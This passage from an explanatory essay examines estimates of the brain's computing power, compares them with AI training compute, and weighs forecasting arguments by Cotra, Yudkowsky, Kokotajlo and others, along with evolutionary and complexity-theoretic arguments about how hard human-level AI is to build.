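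Another estimate comes from programs that recognise objects in pictures. One of them uses about 10<sup>9</sup> FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching their speed takes about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. If a program as good as a person would need 100 times as much, and object recognition occupies between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the brain, the whole brain comes to between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s. Carlsmith calls the factor of 100 and the share of the brain "very made-up".

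Physics may set an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules. A brain that runs on 20 watts can therefore erase at most about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits a second. An ordinary computer chip erases bits whenever it does arithmetic. If each FLOP erases eight bits, the most efficient possible chip could perform about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s on the brain's energy. In theory, a system can do complicated computations while erasing very few bits, so the limit is not strict. But several experts told Carlsmith they were confident that the brain does not come close to this limit.

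The last method, which Carlsmith only sketches, compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, thought the brain looked no better at this than a single $10,000 chip, which suggests 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts compared the brain with supercomputers and got 10<sup>16</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Both estimates assume that the ratio of communication to computation is the same in brains as in computers, and nobody knows whether it is.

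Carlsmith concluded that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do everything the brain does, with less than a 10% chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> is needed. These are one person's judgements, and Carlsmith warns that the experts who agreed to talk may have leaned towards low figures. But three different methods give figures around 10<sup>15</sup>, which makes a millionfold error less likely than if there were only one method.

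### Why enough is not the same as required

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge when you have seen only one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough to cross the river. A better design might need half as many, but you can't find that out by counting the bricks in the old bridge. Similarly, a program that works differently from a brain might need much less computation.

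The first intelligent machine could also need far more computing power, because a bad program can waste any amount of it. If 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is enough, then some program could do the job at that speed, but people may not know how to write or train it. Carlsmith assumes that a computer with the right software could do whatever a brain can, so the estimate is evidence about how much computing power such a machine would need, not about whether one is possible.

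The estimates are much higher for people who want to copy a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated what this would take at different levels of detail. They also projected when a million dollars would buy enough computing power, using one trend for supercomputers and another for ordinary computers. AI Impacts lists the three levels that experts at their workshop found most plausible:

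| What the copy keeps track of | FLOP/s | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Which neurons fire and how they connect | 10<sup>18</sup> | 2019 or 2042 |
| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> | 2033 or 2068 |
| The chemicals in each cell as well | 10<sup>25</sup> | 2044 or 2087 |

Even the lowest of these estimates is a thousand times Carlsmith's central figure, partly because a copy has to reproduce what a particular brain does, while an AI only has to do the same jobs. The computing power needed also depends heavily on which details of the brain matter. If intelligence needed the chemistry of each cell, the computer would have to be ten million times as powerful as one that only tracks which neurons fire.

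### A lifetime of computation

All these figures are for running a brain that has already learned. For a rough idea of how much computation goes into the learning, we can multiply the brain's speed by the length of a life. Thirty years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s a brain gets through the equivalent of

10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

by the age of thirty. With the rest of Carlsmith's plausible range, the answer is anywhere from 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup>.

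AI companies rarely publish how much computation they use for training, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips, the length of the training or how well the model performs. The research institute Epoch AI made most of the estimates below:

| Model | Year | Estimated training computation (FLOP) | Lifetimes at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 21 |
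| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 6.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2025 | 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 150 |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 460 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 500 |
| Claude Mythos | 2026 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 500 |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest training run with a known size. The figure for Claude Mythos is a guess from *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which assumes that Anthropic used a third of one big data centre for three months. A commenter's estimate was more than twice as high.

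So the biggest models have used hundreds of times as much computation in training as a brain uses in thirty years, and several times as much even at the top of Carlsmith's range. GPT-4 used about twenty times as much as the brain, and it could not do most people's jobs. Perhaps brains learn much more from each operation, or perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is too low an estimate for the brain. A baby also starts with a brain that evolution has shaped, while a new network starts with random numbers. The comparison slightly understates what the models achieve, though, because they learn dozens of languages and more facts than anybody could read in thirty years.

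Training computation is not a very good guide to which AI model is better. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but did not seem much better than smaller ones such as Claude Opus 4.

### Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used figures like these to forecast when AI would transform the world. The method had three steps:

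1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such an AI. Cotra took a weighted average of several guesses. Most assumed a network about as powerful as a brain, and differed over whether it would have to practise tasks that last seconds or years. One started from a human lifetime, and another from all of animal evolution.
2. Estimate how much computation the largest training run could use each year, given what companies would spend, how cheap chips would get and how much better the training methods would become.
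3. Find the year in which the second figure overtakes the first.

Cotra's forecast gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, as the blogger Scott Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors*. By 2022, Cotra had moved her estimate to about 2040. In 2026, Alexander found in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that a date in the 2050s no longer looked plausible.

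Cotra's forecast missed mainly because she badly underestimated how fast training methods would improve, and less because of its biological guesses. She expected the methods to become about 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. She had based her estimate mostly on one study of image recognition, and wrote at the time that she had researched this part least. She predicted the growth in spending and the fall in prices fairly well.

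Cotra's figures implied that the useful computation in the largest training runs would grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Over six years, the rate she expected would multiply that computation by about 2,200, while the actual rate multiplies it by about 1.5 million. At her expected rate, a 1.5-million-fold increase would have taken eleven years.

Alexander reports that when John Crox put the real figures into a later version of the model, its forecast moved to 2030. That is impressive, but correcting a forecast afterwards is easier than getting it right in advance, and 2030 has not arrived. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the institute tested six AI models, including the two that led its capability index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard the institute expects of employees.

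### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, thought the whole method was wrong. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues with a series of imaginary forecasters. The first is based on Moravec, whose 1988 book used a similar estimate of the brain's power to predict human-level AI by about 2010.

Yudkowsky's main argument is that brains and computers use computation so differently that we can infer little about how much one needs from how much the other uses. He draws an analogy with energy. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That inference looks silly because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks the same inference about computation would look just as silly if we knew as much about how they use it.

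In his view, the date depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to plot on a graph. Better knowledge keeps reducing the computing power needed, so the amount available should eventually be enough, but nobody can say when.

Yudkowsky also doubted that new ideas reduce the computation a task needs at a steady rate. Cotra assumed that better methods halve it every two or three years. By his calculation, this implies that programmers in 2006 could have used the methods they had to match AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. That is hard to believe, since methods for training such deep networks barely existed in 2006. Cotra did underestimate how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed,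 as this example suggests.

Yudkowsky's comparison with energy is a good argument against using the brain to predict a date. It does not show that the brain's computation is useless as an upper limit. Yudkowsky is confident that a skilled builder could make a mind that uses fewer operations than a brain. One of his reasons is that a fast chip can do in sequence what slow neurons do in parallel, but many slow parts can't always match a fast chip, because some steps need the results of earlier ones.

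Yudkowsky expected people to find a new approach before Cotra's date, but Alexander judged in early 2026 that no shift that large had happened. Progress had mostly come from more computation and steadily better methods, as Cotra assumed. Yudkowsky was right, though, that AI would probably come sooner than she said.

### Memory, bandwidth and power

To do what a brain does, a computer must store a lot of information and retrieve it quickly, as well as perform enough operations. Moravec guessed that each synapse stores about one byte, which makes 100 terabytes for 100 trillion synapses. The H100, a chip that AI companies have used widely since 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and has 80 gigabytes of memory. One H100 matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain's speed, but it would take 1,250 of them to match Moravec's estimate for its memory.

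Memory has been a practical problem for people who simulate brains. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, whose simulation would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store the strengths of its synapses. He didn't have that much memory, so the computer recomputed the model brain's anatomy at every step.

Bandwidth, the rate at which a computer can move data, is often the bottleneck for AI models too. A chip can't do arithmetic while it waits for numbers to arrive from memory or another chip. Carlsmith's estimates assume enough memory and bandwidth to keep the computer busy. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows how much memory and bandwidth can matter. In a year when the world's capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold, its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, by a measure that also counts memory and communication between chips.

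The brain compares best with computers on power use. Over thirty years, a brain running on 20 watts uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in six months. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. At full power, it would use the brain's thirty-year total in 17 seconds.

The brain's computing efficiency is harder to estimate. The data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, or 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, it does about 80 times as much computation per watt as the data centre. At 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s it does about 8,000 times as much per watt, and at 10<sup>13</sup> it does slightly less. So people who say that the brain is thousands of times as efficient as a computer are assuming a high estimate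 of how much it computes.

### When the number would not matter

If Penrose is right that brains do something no program can reproduce, then no number of FLOP/s is enough. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that people can never find a good enough model of the brain, then a big enough computer could exist, but nobody would have such a model to run on it. Searle's view does not affect these estimates, because it is about understanding and not behaviour.

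The estimates also don't depend on whether brains really compute. Carlsmith assumes only that a computer can calculate which signals a brain's cells would send, not that the brain performs anything like a FLOP. Similarly, a simple calculator can work out what the arms of Watt's governor will do, even if the governor itself computes nothing.

If brain activity has no built-in aim and people get much of their ability from their surroundings, the estimate for running a brain still holds, but the lifetime figure is less useful. A Yandruwandha cook did not have to spend thirty years working out how to prepare nardoo safely, because earlier generations had done it, and the lifetime figure of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP leaves out their computation. A machine that learns from books gets the same kind of help, so it doesn't necessarily need more computation than a person.

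The view that people rationalise choices made unconsciously changes the estimate of computing power least, because a count of synapses includes those unconscious processes. It is still a good reason not to judge the brain by the thinking people notice themselves doing. Moravec rated a person doing sums at less than one instruction a second.

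## What the evolution of intelligence says about how hard it is to find

The number of synapses in the brain can suggest how big a computer would be enough, but not how hard it is to find the right program. Evolution might give a better idea of the difficulty. Natural selection has no foresight, yet it produced human intelligence by keeping accidental changes that helped animals to breed. Engineers can plan ahead, so perhaps they should be able to produce intelligence too, and faster.

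Moravec argued in 1976 that evolved intelligence should give people "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order", a view Shulman and Bostrom quote in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). He compared it with flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people did. Chalmers argues that evolution produced human intelligence without miracles, so people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

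The comparison with flight leaves out how often each trait evolved. Birds, bats and insects evolved flight separately, so it can't be a fluke, but human-level intelligence evolved only once, as far as anybody knows. If evolution typically produces such intelligence on only one planet in a billion, then the fact that it evolved on ours is poor evidence that engineers will build it soon.

### Everyone descends from a success

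However rarely intelligence evolves, everyone who wonders about it lives on a planet where it did. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people ignore this effect when they reason that flukes are unlikely, so human intelligence probably wasn't one.

Suppose the universe has 10<sup>20</sup> planets that suit life, which is fewer than the number of stars estimated from telescope observations. If intelligence arises on 1 in 10 of these planets, it arises on 10<sup>19</sup> of them, and if it arises on only 1 in a billion, it still arises on 10<sup>11</sup>. Suppose you start out thinking these two rates are equally likely. Philosophers have two main rules for how much your own existence should change your mind, and the rules give very different answers.

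Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself among, such as all intelligent beings. On either hypothesis, every intelligent being finds that intelligence arose on its planet, so finding that it arose on yours leaves the odds at 1 to 1.

Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence is also a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. You multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in situations just like yours. If each of these planets has the same number of people, the odds become 10<sup>19</sup> to 10<sup>11</sup>, or 10<sup>8</sup> to 1 in favour of easy intelligence.

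The first answer depends on the size of the universe, because the selection effect hides the difficulty of evolving intelligence only if the universe is big enough to contain observers even if the hard hypothesis is true. If there were only ten suitable planets, the hard hypothesis would give a 1 in 100 million chance that anybody existed. Our existence would then be strong evidence for the easy hypothesis on either rule.

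Shulman and Bostrom use a simpler case to show how the rules work. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely under the self-sampling assumption, while tails is a hundred times as likely under the self-indication assumption. Then you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under self-sampling, heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails, because everyone would be in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people after tails. Under self-indication, heads and tails are now equally likely.

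Both rules have awkward consequences. With self-sampling, the answer can depend on whom you include in your reference class, and there is no agreed way to choose one. With self-indication, your existence can outweigh almost any evidence. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that evidence from biology makes it a trillion trillion times more likely that intelligence evolves on only 1 planet in 10<sup>1000</sup> than that it evolves easily. Someone who follows the rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it evolves easily. It is hard to believe that anyone could learn so much about biology just from the fact that they exist.

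Even the self-indication assumption tends to favour the view that intelligence is moderately hard to evolve, rather than as easy as possible, though still far from a freak accident. If intelligence usually arose early and spread between the stars, few people would find themselves on a 4.5-billion-year-old planet with no sign of intelligent life elsewhere.

### Crows, octopuses and Turing's wolf

Some evidence from biology is useful even on the self-sampling assumption. Our ancestors had to evolve everything intelligence requires, or we wouldn't be here to notice. But other animals didn't have to evolve the same abilities separately. If some did, those abilities are probably not very hard to evolve.

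The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely simple nervous system, lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems and can remember, use tools and communicate by sight. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So flexible learning and tool use evolved from very simple brains several times.

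This evidence has gaps. An octopus's brain may work in a way that could never evolve into anything like a human's, just as a chess program can't be developed into a doctor. All these animals also inherited neurons from the same ancestor, which may have had other features that happened to help intelligence evolve and that nobody has noticed. Eyes, similarly, evolved in many separate lines, but they all use opsins, a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had.

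No living animal besides people has evolved human-level intelligence. That could mean that getting from a crow's intelligence to a person's is very hard for evolution. But the first species to develop technology may also prevent others from developing it, as people may have done when they spread across the world and every other human-like species died out.

Human-level intelligence may also be rare because it is seldom a net advantage. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, notes that horseshoe crabs have survived for over 450 million years without it, while the human brain is about 2% of the body's weight and uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Klotz uses these facts to question whether general intelligence is as valuable as AI researchers assume. They also make its rarity weaker evidence that it is hard to evolve, since a trait that uses a lot of energy and is rarely useful will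 be rare even if it is easy to evolve.

In his 1948 report, Turing saw little reason to think that a wolf would gain any advantage from a mutation that gave it a human cortex, because nothing would organise the cortex. The mutation might help if it spread through a small community of animals that could already speak, which he called "parrot-like wolves", because they could then pass information from one generation to the next. On this account, evolution needed a suitable brain and a speaking community in the same place, and the combination could be rare even if neither was especially hard to produce. AI developers already have a speaking community and the many books it has written.

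### Hard steps

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in roughly another billion, so intelligence took most of the available time to evolve. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this would be a strange coincidence if intelligence were easy to evolve, because nothing obvious connects the pace of evolution with the life of a star. If intelligence usually evolved in much less time than a planet stays habitable, we should expect to have arrived early. If it usually takes far longer, it will evolve on only a few planets before they become uninhabitable, and on many of those it will evolve late.

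Robin Hanson explains the reasoning with locks. A burglar has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and you hear only about burglars who finish in time. Those burglars open the easy locks quickly. But they spend about as long on the 100-hour lock as on the 1-hour lock, and would spend about as long on one that takes a million years on average, because anyone who took longer ran out of time.

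Carter's "hard steps" are like the hard locks. They are evolutionary changes that would usually take longer than the planet has. The chance of completing *n* of them in sequence by time *t* is roughly proportional to *t<sup>n</sup>*. If a planet stays habitable for 5.6 billion years, the share of successful planets that succeed within the first 4.5 billion is therefore

(4.5 / 5.6)<sup>*n*</sup>

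| Number of hard steps | Share that succeed at least as early as Earth |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 7 | 22% |
| 20 | 1% |
| 100 | 3 in 10 billion |

Earth's history fits a handful of hard steps well but rules out a hundred, so luck can't have sped up the evolution of brains at every stage. In this model, luck also probably played little part in the last 6 million years, since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there were seven hard steps and the last was the arrival of human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six also fell in that period is less than 1%. The evolution of the differences between Donald Kellogg and the chimpanzee Gua therefore probably required at most one very lucky step.

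But the model limits only how many hard steps there were, not how hard each one was, so a single step with a one-in-a-billion chance would still fit the timing.

In 2025 the geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues questioned the model in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life*. They suggest there may have been no hard steps. Perhaps each major change happened fairly soon after conditions allowed it, and people arrived late because the planet was slow to become suitable. Complex animals, for example, need oxygen, and for most of Earth's history the air had too little of it. Some changes may look unique only because the first species to make them crowded out later ones, or because other species also made them but died out without leaving a trace.

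This is a good answer to Carter's coincidence, because it explains the late arrival of intelligence without appealing to luck. It doesn't rule out luck, though, and biologists would need evidence of separate origins, or of life on other planets, to settle the matter. If Mills and his colleagues are right, much of the delay came from waiting for oxygen and has no bearing on AI.

### The cost of running evolution again

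If intelligence was not too hard to evolve, people could in theory get it by running evolution on a computer. They would create random variations of a simulated brain, test them, keep the best and repeat. Shulman and Bostrom estimated what this would take. They ignored everything before nervous systems appeared, less than a billion years ago, because engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell:

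1. The world has about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10<sup>5</sup>, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons.
2. Other animals might bring the total to 10<sup>25</sup>.
3. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 FLOP/s.
4. To fit a billion years into one, the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life.

Multiplying these figures gives 10<sup>37</sup> FLOP/s for a year. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup>, depending on how detailed the neuron model is, although the inputs they list suggest a lower end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>. Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle has about 7 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s, so even the simple model would need more than 10<sup>16</sup> data centres like it.

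Engineers could do much better than evolution, which was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of its selection was for other things, such as the endless contest between immune systems and parasites, and it keeps producing mutations that are always fatal. Engineers could also replace the forest and the savannah with a series of increasingly difficult tests. Shulman and Bostrom say that, for all anyone knows, these improvements could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10<sup>5</sup>, 10<sup>10</sup> or 10<sup>25</sup>. The largest reduction would let a good phone do the search, while the smallest would leave it beyond any computer on Earth.

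That uncertainty makes the estimate nearly useless for predicting when AI will arrive, though Cotra used a similar one as the most demanding guess in her forecast. The selection effect adds to the problem, because if evolution produces intelligence on only one planet in a billion, a faithful rerun would have to simulate about a billion planets to have a good chance of producing it.

### Inferring a program from behaviour

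Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can study creatures that are already intelligent. They may be able to learn how to produce intelligent behaviour by collecting enough examples of it.

Turing gave a reason for caution in his 1950 paper. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and replied to one sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Even if each unit held just one binary digit, there would be about 10<sup>301</sup> possible programs of that size, far too many to test.

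Turing was answering people who thought humans can't be machines because nobody has found the rules that govern their behaviour. His example shows that a machine's rules can be impossible to find in practice even if they are short. So a builder can't count on finding a mind's program by watching what the mind does.

But some programs are easy to infer. Anyone who sees a machine turn 3 into 6, 5 into 10 and 8 into 16 can guess that it will turn 9 into 18. Turing's program presumably scrambled its numbers as a cipher does, so that similar questions got unrelated answers. People are more predictable. Someone who takes milk in their tea today, for example, will probably take it tomorrow.

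### A claimed proof that learning is infeasible

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that human behaviour is on the hard side of this line. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation. But they argue that no method, present or future, can learn to behave like a person from examples in a realistic amount of time, and that any AI people make in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy".

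They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can collect as many error-free examples as time allows, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Ingenia has to use these examples to find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that responds to new situations as a person might.

The standard for success is very low. Let *n* be the number of binary digits needed to describe a situation. The program only has to beat random guessing by a margin that shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*. If half of all possible responses count as human-like, guessing scores 50%. With *n* = 100 and a margin of 1/*n*, a score of 51% is enough. Ingenia's method also doesn't have to work every time, as long as its chance of working doesn't shrink too fast.

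A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. If the time grows as *n*<sup>3</sup>, a problem with *n* = 100 takes a million steps. If it grows as 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the same problem takes about 10<sup>30</sup> steps.

The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive a stream of examples, each of which is a string of *n* binary digits with a label of 0 or 1. Somebody promises you that either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. You have to say which. The proof goes like this:

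1. Suppose that some fast method solves Ingenia's problem, whatever the source of the examples.
2. Give it the puzzle's strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours".
3. Test the program it produces on new examples. Do this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a good short program exists. If it doesn't, there almost certainly isn't one.
5. So the method would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. But Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so there is no such method.

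The puzzle's intractability depends on a theorem and an unproven assumption. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that the puzzle is NP-hard. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as very large sudoku grids. NP-hard here means that a fast way to solve the puzzle would, with the help of some random choices, give a fast way to solve every problem in NP. Most experts believe that no such way exists, but nobody has proved it. Formally, the assumption is that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly with random choices and a small chance of error.

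In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of a different assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a machine-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the NP problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true together. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the number of statements involved. The refutation shows that the time can grow more slowly, but not that 3-SAT is tractable.

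For example, an algorithm that takes 2<sup>√*n*</sup> steps would refute the hypothesis. With 10,000 statements, that is 2<sup>100</sup> steps, which is far fewer than 2<sup>10,000</sup> but still about 10<sup>30</sup>. Whether every problem in NP has a fast solution remains open, and Hirahara's theorem doesn't use the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the refutation doesn't affect the assumption behind Ingenia's problem. It does weaken any claim that NP-hard problems must take *exponential* time, and it shows that experts can be wrong about which problems are hard.

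### What the theorem covers

One detail of Hirahara's theorem makes it less discouraging for developers. Whenever one of Hirahara's puzzles has a short program to find, that program follows a simple rule, in which the label shows whether certain positions in the string contain an odd number of 1s. If the string has a thousand positions, a computer can take a few thousand examples and find a working rule by solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is telling whether the rule fits into an unusually short program, so a developer who accepted a somewhat longer one would have no trouble with these examples.

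Other problems seem to stay hard however long the program is. If secure ciphers exist, nobody can learn to predict their output just from seeing numbers before and after encryption. So there are probably things that no fast method can learn, as Turing's challenge suggests. The important question is whether human behaviour is one of them.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof never addresses this. Ingenia's examples come from people in the informal description, but the proof lets them come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, and step 2 depends on that freedom. The proof therefore does not rule out a method that is excellent at learning from people but useless on Hirahara's strings.

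To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step still holds, so the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to label the photographs, yet computers learned to do this well in 2012. The same reasoning would even imply that a computer can't feasibly learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint, which is a trivial task.

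The proof does show, given its assumption, that for any fast learning method there is some source of examples it can't learn from. Computer scientists have known roughly that since the 1980s. But a hard general problem can have easy cases. If each condition in a 3-SAT problem involves only two statements, a computer can solve it quickly. Human behaviour has a lot of structure too. People who play chess nearly always make legal moves, and people who write English mostly use English words. A method that suits this structure may learn quickly, even though it would fail on other examples.

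A defender of the proof could reply that people can carry out any program, including a cipher, with pen and paper, so human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy answers that if the examples include what people write down along the way, the learner's task may become much easier. If the examples leave out something essential, such as a secret key, the learner will fail, but so would another person, and an AI doesn't need to break every code to be as intelligent as a human.

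Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as an argument about people, but Guerzhoy acknowledges that it doesn't show human behaviour is easy to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues also predict that AI systems that seem human-like will fail stricter tests. They may be right about particular systems, but the theorem gives no reason to expect those failures.

### Children and the theorem

The theorem is about how hard it is to find a program for human-like behaviour, not how hard it is to run one, so the existence of adult brains does not contradict it. Van Rooij and colleagues say that the theorem holds even if all human thinking is tractable.

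Children are a more serious problem for van Rooij and colleagues. From examples of how people behave, a child learns within about twenty years to behave like a person, which is far better than slightly beating chance. Ingenia may use any learning method, including whatever method a child's brain uses. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then at least one computational method can learn human behaviour in a reasonable time. This counts against the conclusion they draw about AI, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because children can't learn from every possible source of examples either. Children would be hopeless at Turing's sixteen-figure numbers, for example.

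They could reply that children start with a brain that evolution has prepared, and that finding this starting point is the intractable part. In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that theories on which evolution gave people efficient ways to think only move the difficulty from thinking to evolution.

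Evolution did find the starting point, however. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that anyone who calls this task intractable for a physical process must accept either that problems in NP have fast solutions or that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the first easier to believe. A simpler option is to give up the claim that the task is intractable, since nobody has proved it.

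The self-sampling assumption makes the appeal to luck more plausible than it sounds, because in a big enough universe intelligence will arise somewhere even if it is very unlikely on any one planet, and observers will find themselves only where it did. But if it arose on only 1 planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>, the universe would have to be far larger than the part astronomers can see. That part has perhaps 10<sup>24</sup> stars, so we should expect it to contain no intelligent life.

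## What today's AI systems show about the rival views

AI developers have taken a different route from evolution. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, begins as a network whose connections have random strengths. Developers train it to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text, then train it further on problems and on people's ratings of its answers. Nobody copies a brain, so these systems give researchers a chance to find out whether a capable machine has to work like a brain.

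### Birds and aeroplanes

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo (2021) imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who doubts that people will fly soon. The sceptic argues that nobody understands how birds soar long distances without flapping or how they steer without crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. People built aeroplanes even though all of this was true.

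Before powered flight, people lacked a light and powerful engine. Kokotajlo guessed that powered flight came soon after engines matched bird muscle in power per kilogram, then had an assistant collect figures for old engines. The figures fitted the guess, though the assistant couldn't find any for many of the engines. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane, but not the decade in which it appeared.

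Suppose a simple network ten times the size of a human brain would be just as intelligent. Evolution would still have favoured something like the intricate brain people have, because a brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and would not fit through the birth canal. A simple design might also need more practice, which would lengthen childhood and leave children exposed to predators for longer. Some of the brain's complexity may exist to make people want food and children, and have little to do with intelligence. We should therefore expect a complicated brain whether or not intelligence requires one, so the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI is hard to build.

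A critic who wants to use some feature of the brain as an argument against AI must also show that machines need the feature and that people are unlikely to find a way to supply it soon after they have big enough computers.

Flight is only one example, and Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence. Another is fertiliser factories, which use far more heat than the bacteria in clover roots but help to feed billions of people. Chemists built them long before anyone knew how the bacteria fix nitrogen. A fair survey would also include things that people still can't make, however much engine power they have, such as a machine that heals its own cuts or grows from a seed.

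### How much people learn from

The ability to learn from very little data is the best candidate for a feature that machines need and lack. In 2023, Warstadt and colleagues ran the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child gets. They estimated that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13. Alibaba trained Qwen3, a family of models it released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times the upper estimate for a child.

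Kokotajlo sketches why slow learning could matter. Companies have plenty of data about call centres but very little about how to lead an army or design a new kind of chip. A slow learner would make many expensive mistakes in such jobs, and by the time it had learned enough, the job might have changed. Kokotajlo thinks this is a good argument but doesn't accept it. He suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that aeroplanes had to use energy as efficiently as birds.

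The comparison of word counts somewhat exaggerates children's advantage over AI models. A child also learns from years of sights, sounds and touch, and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Qwen3 learned more than a hundred languages. The best entries in the BabyLM Challenge did better on its tests than some models trained on trillions of words, so a network can learn a good deal of language from about as many words as a child encounters. Developers also need to train a model only once to run as many copies as they like, while every child has to learn language anew. Even so, the gap is huge and suggests that brains have ways of learning that AI developers haven't found.

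### How the networks resemble brains

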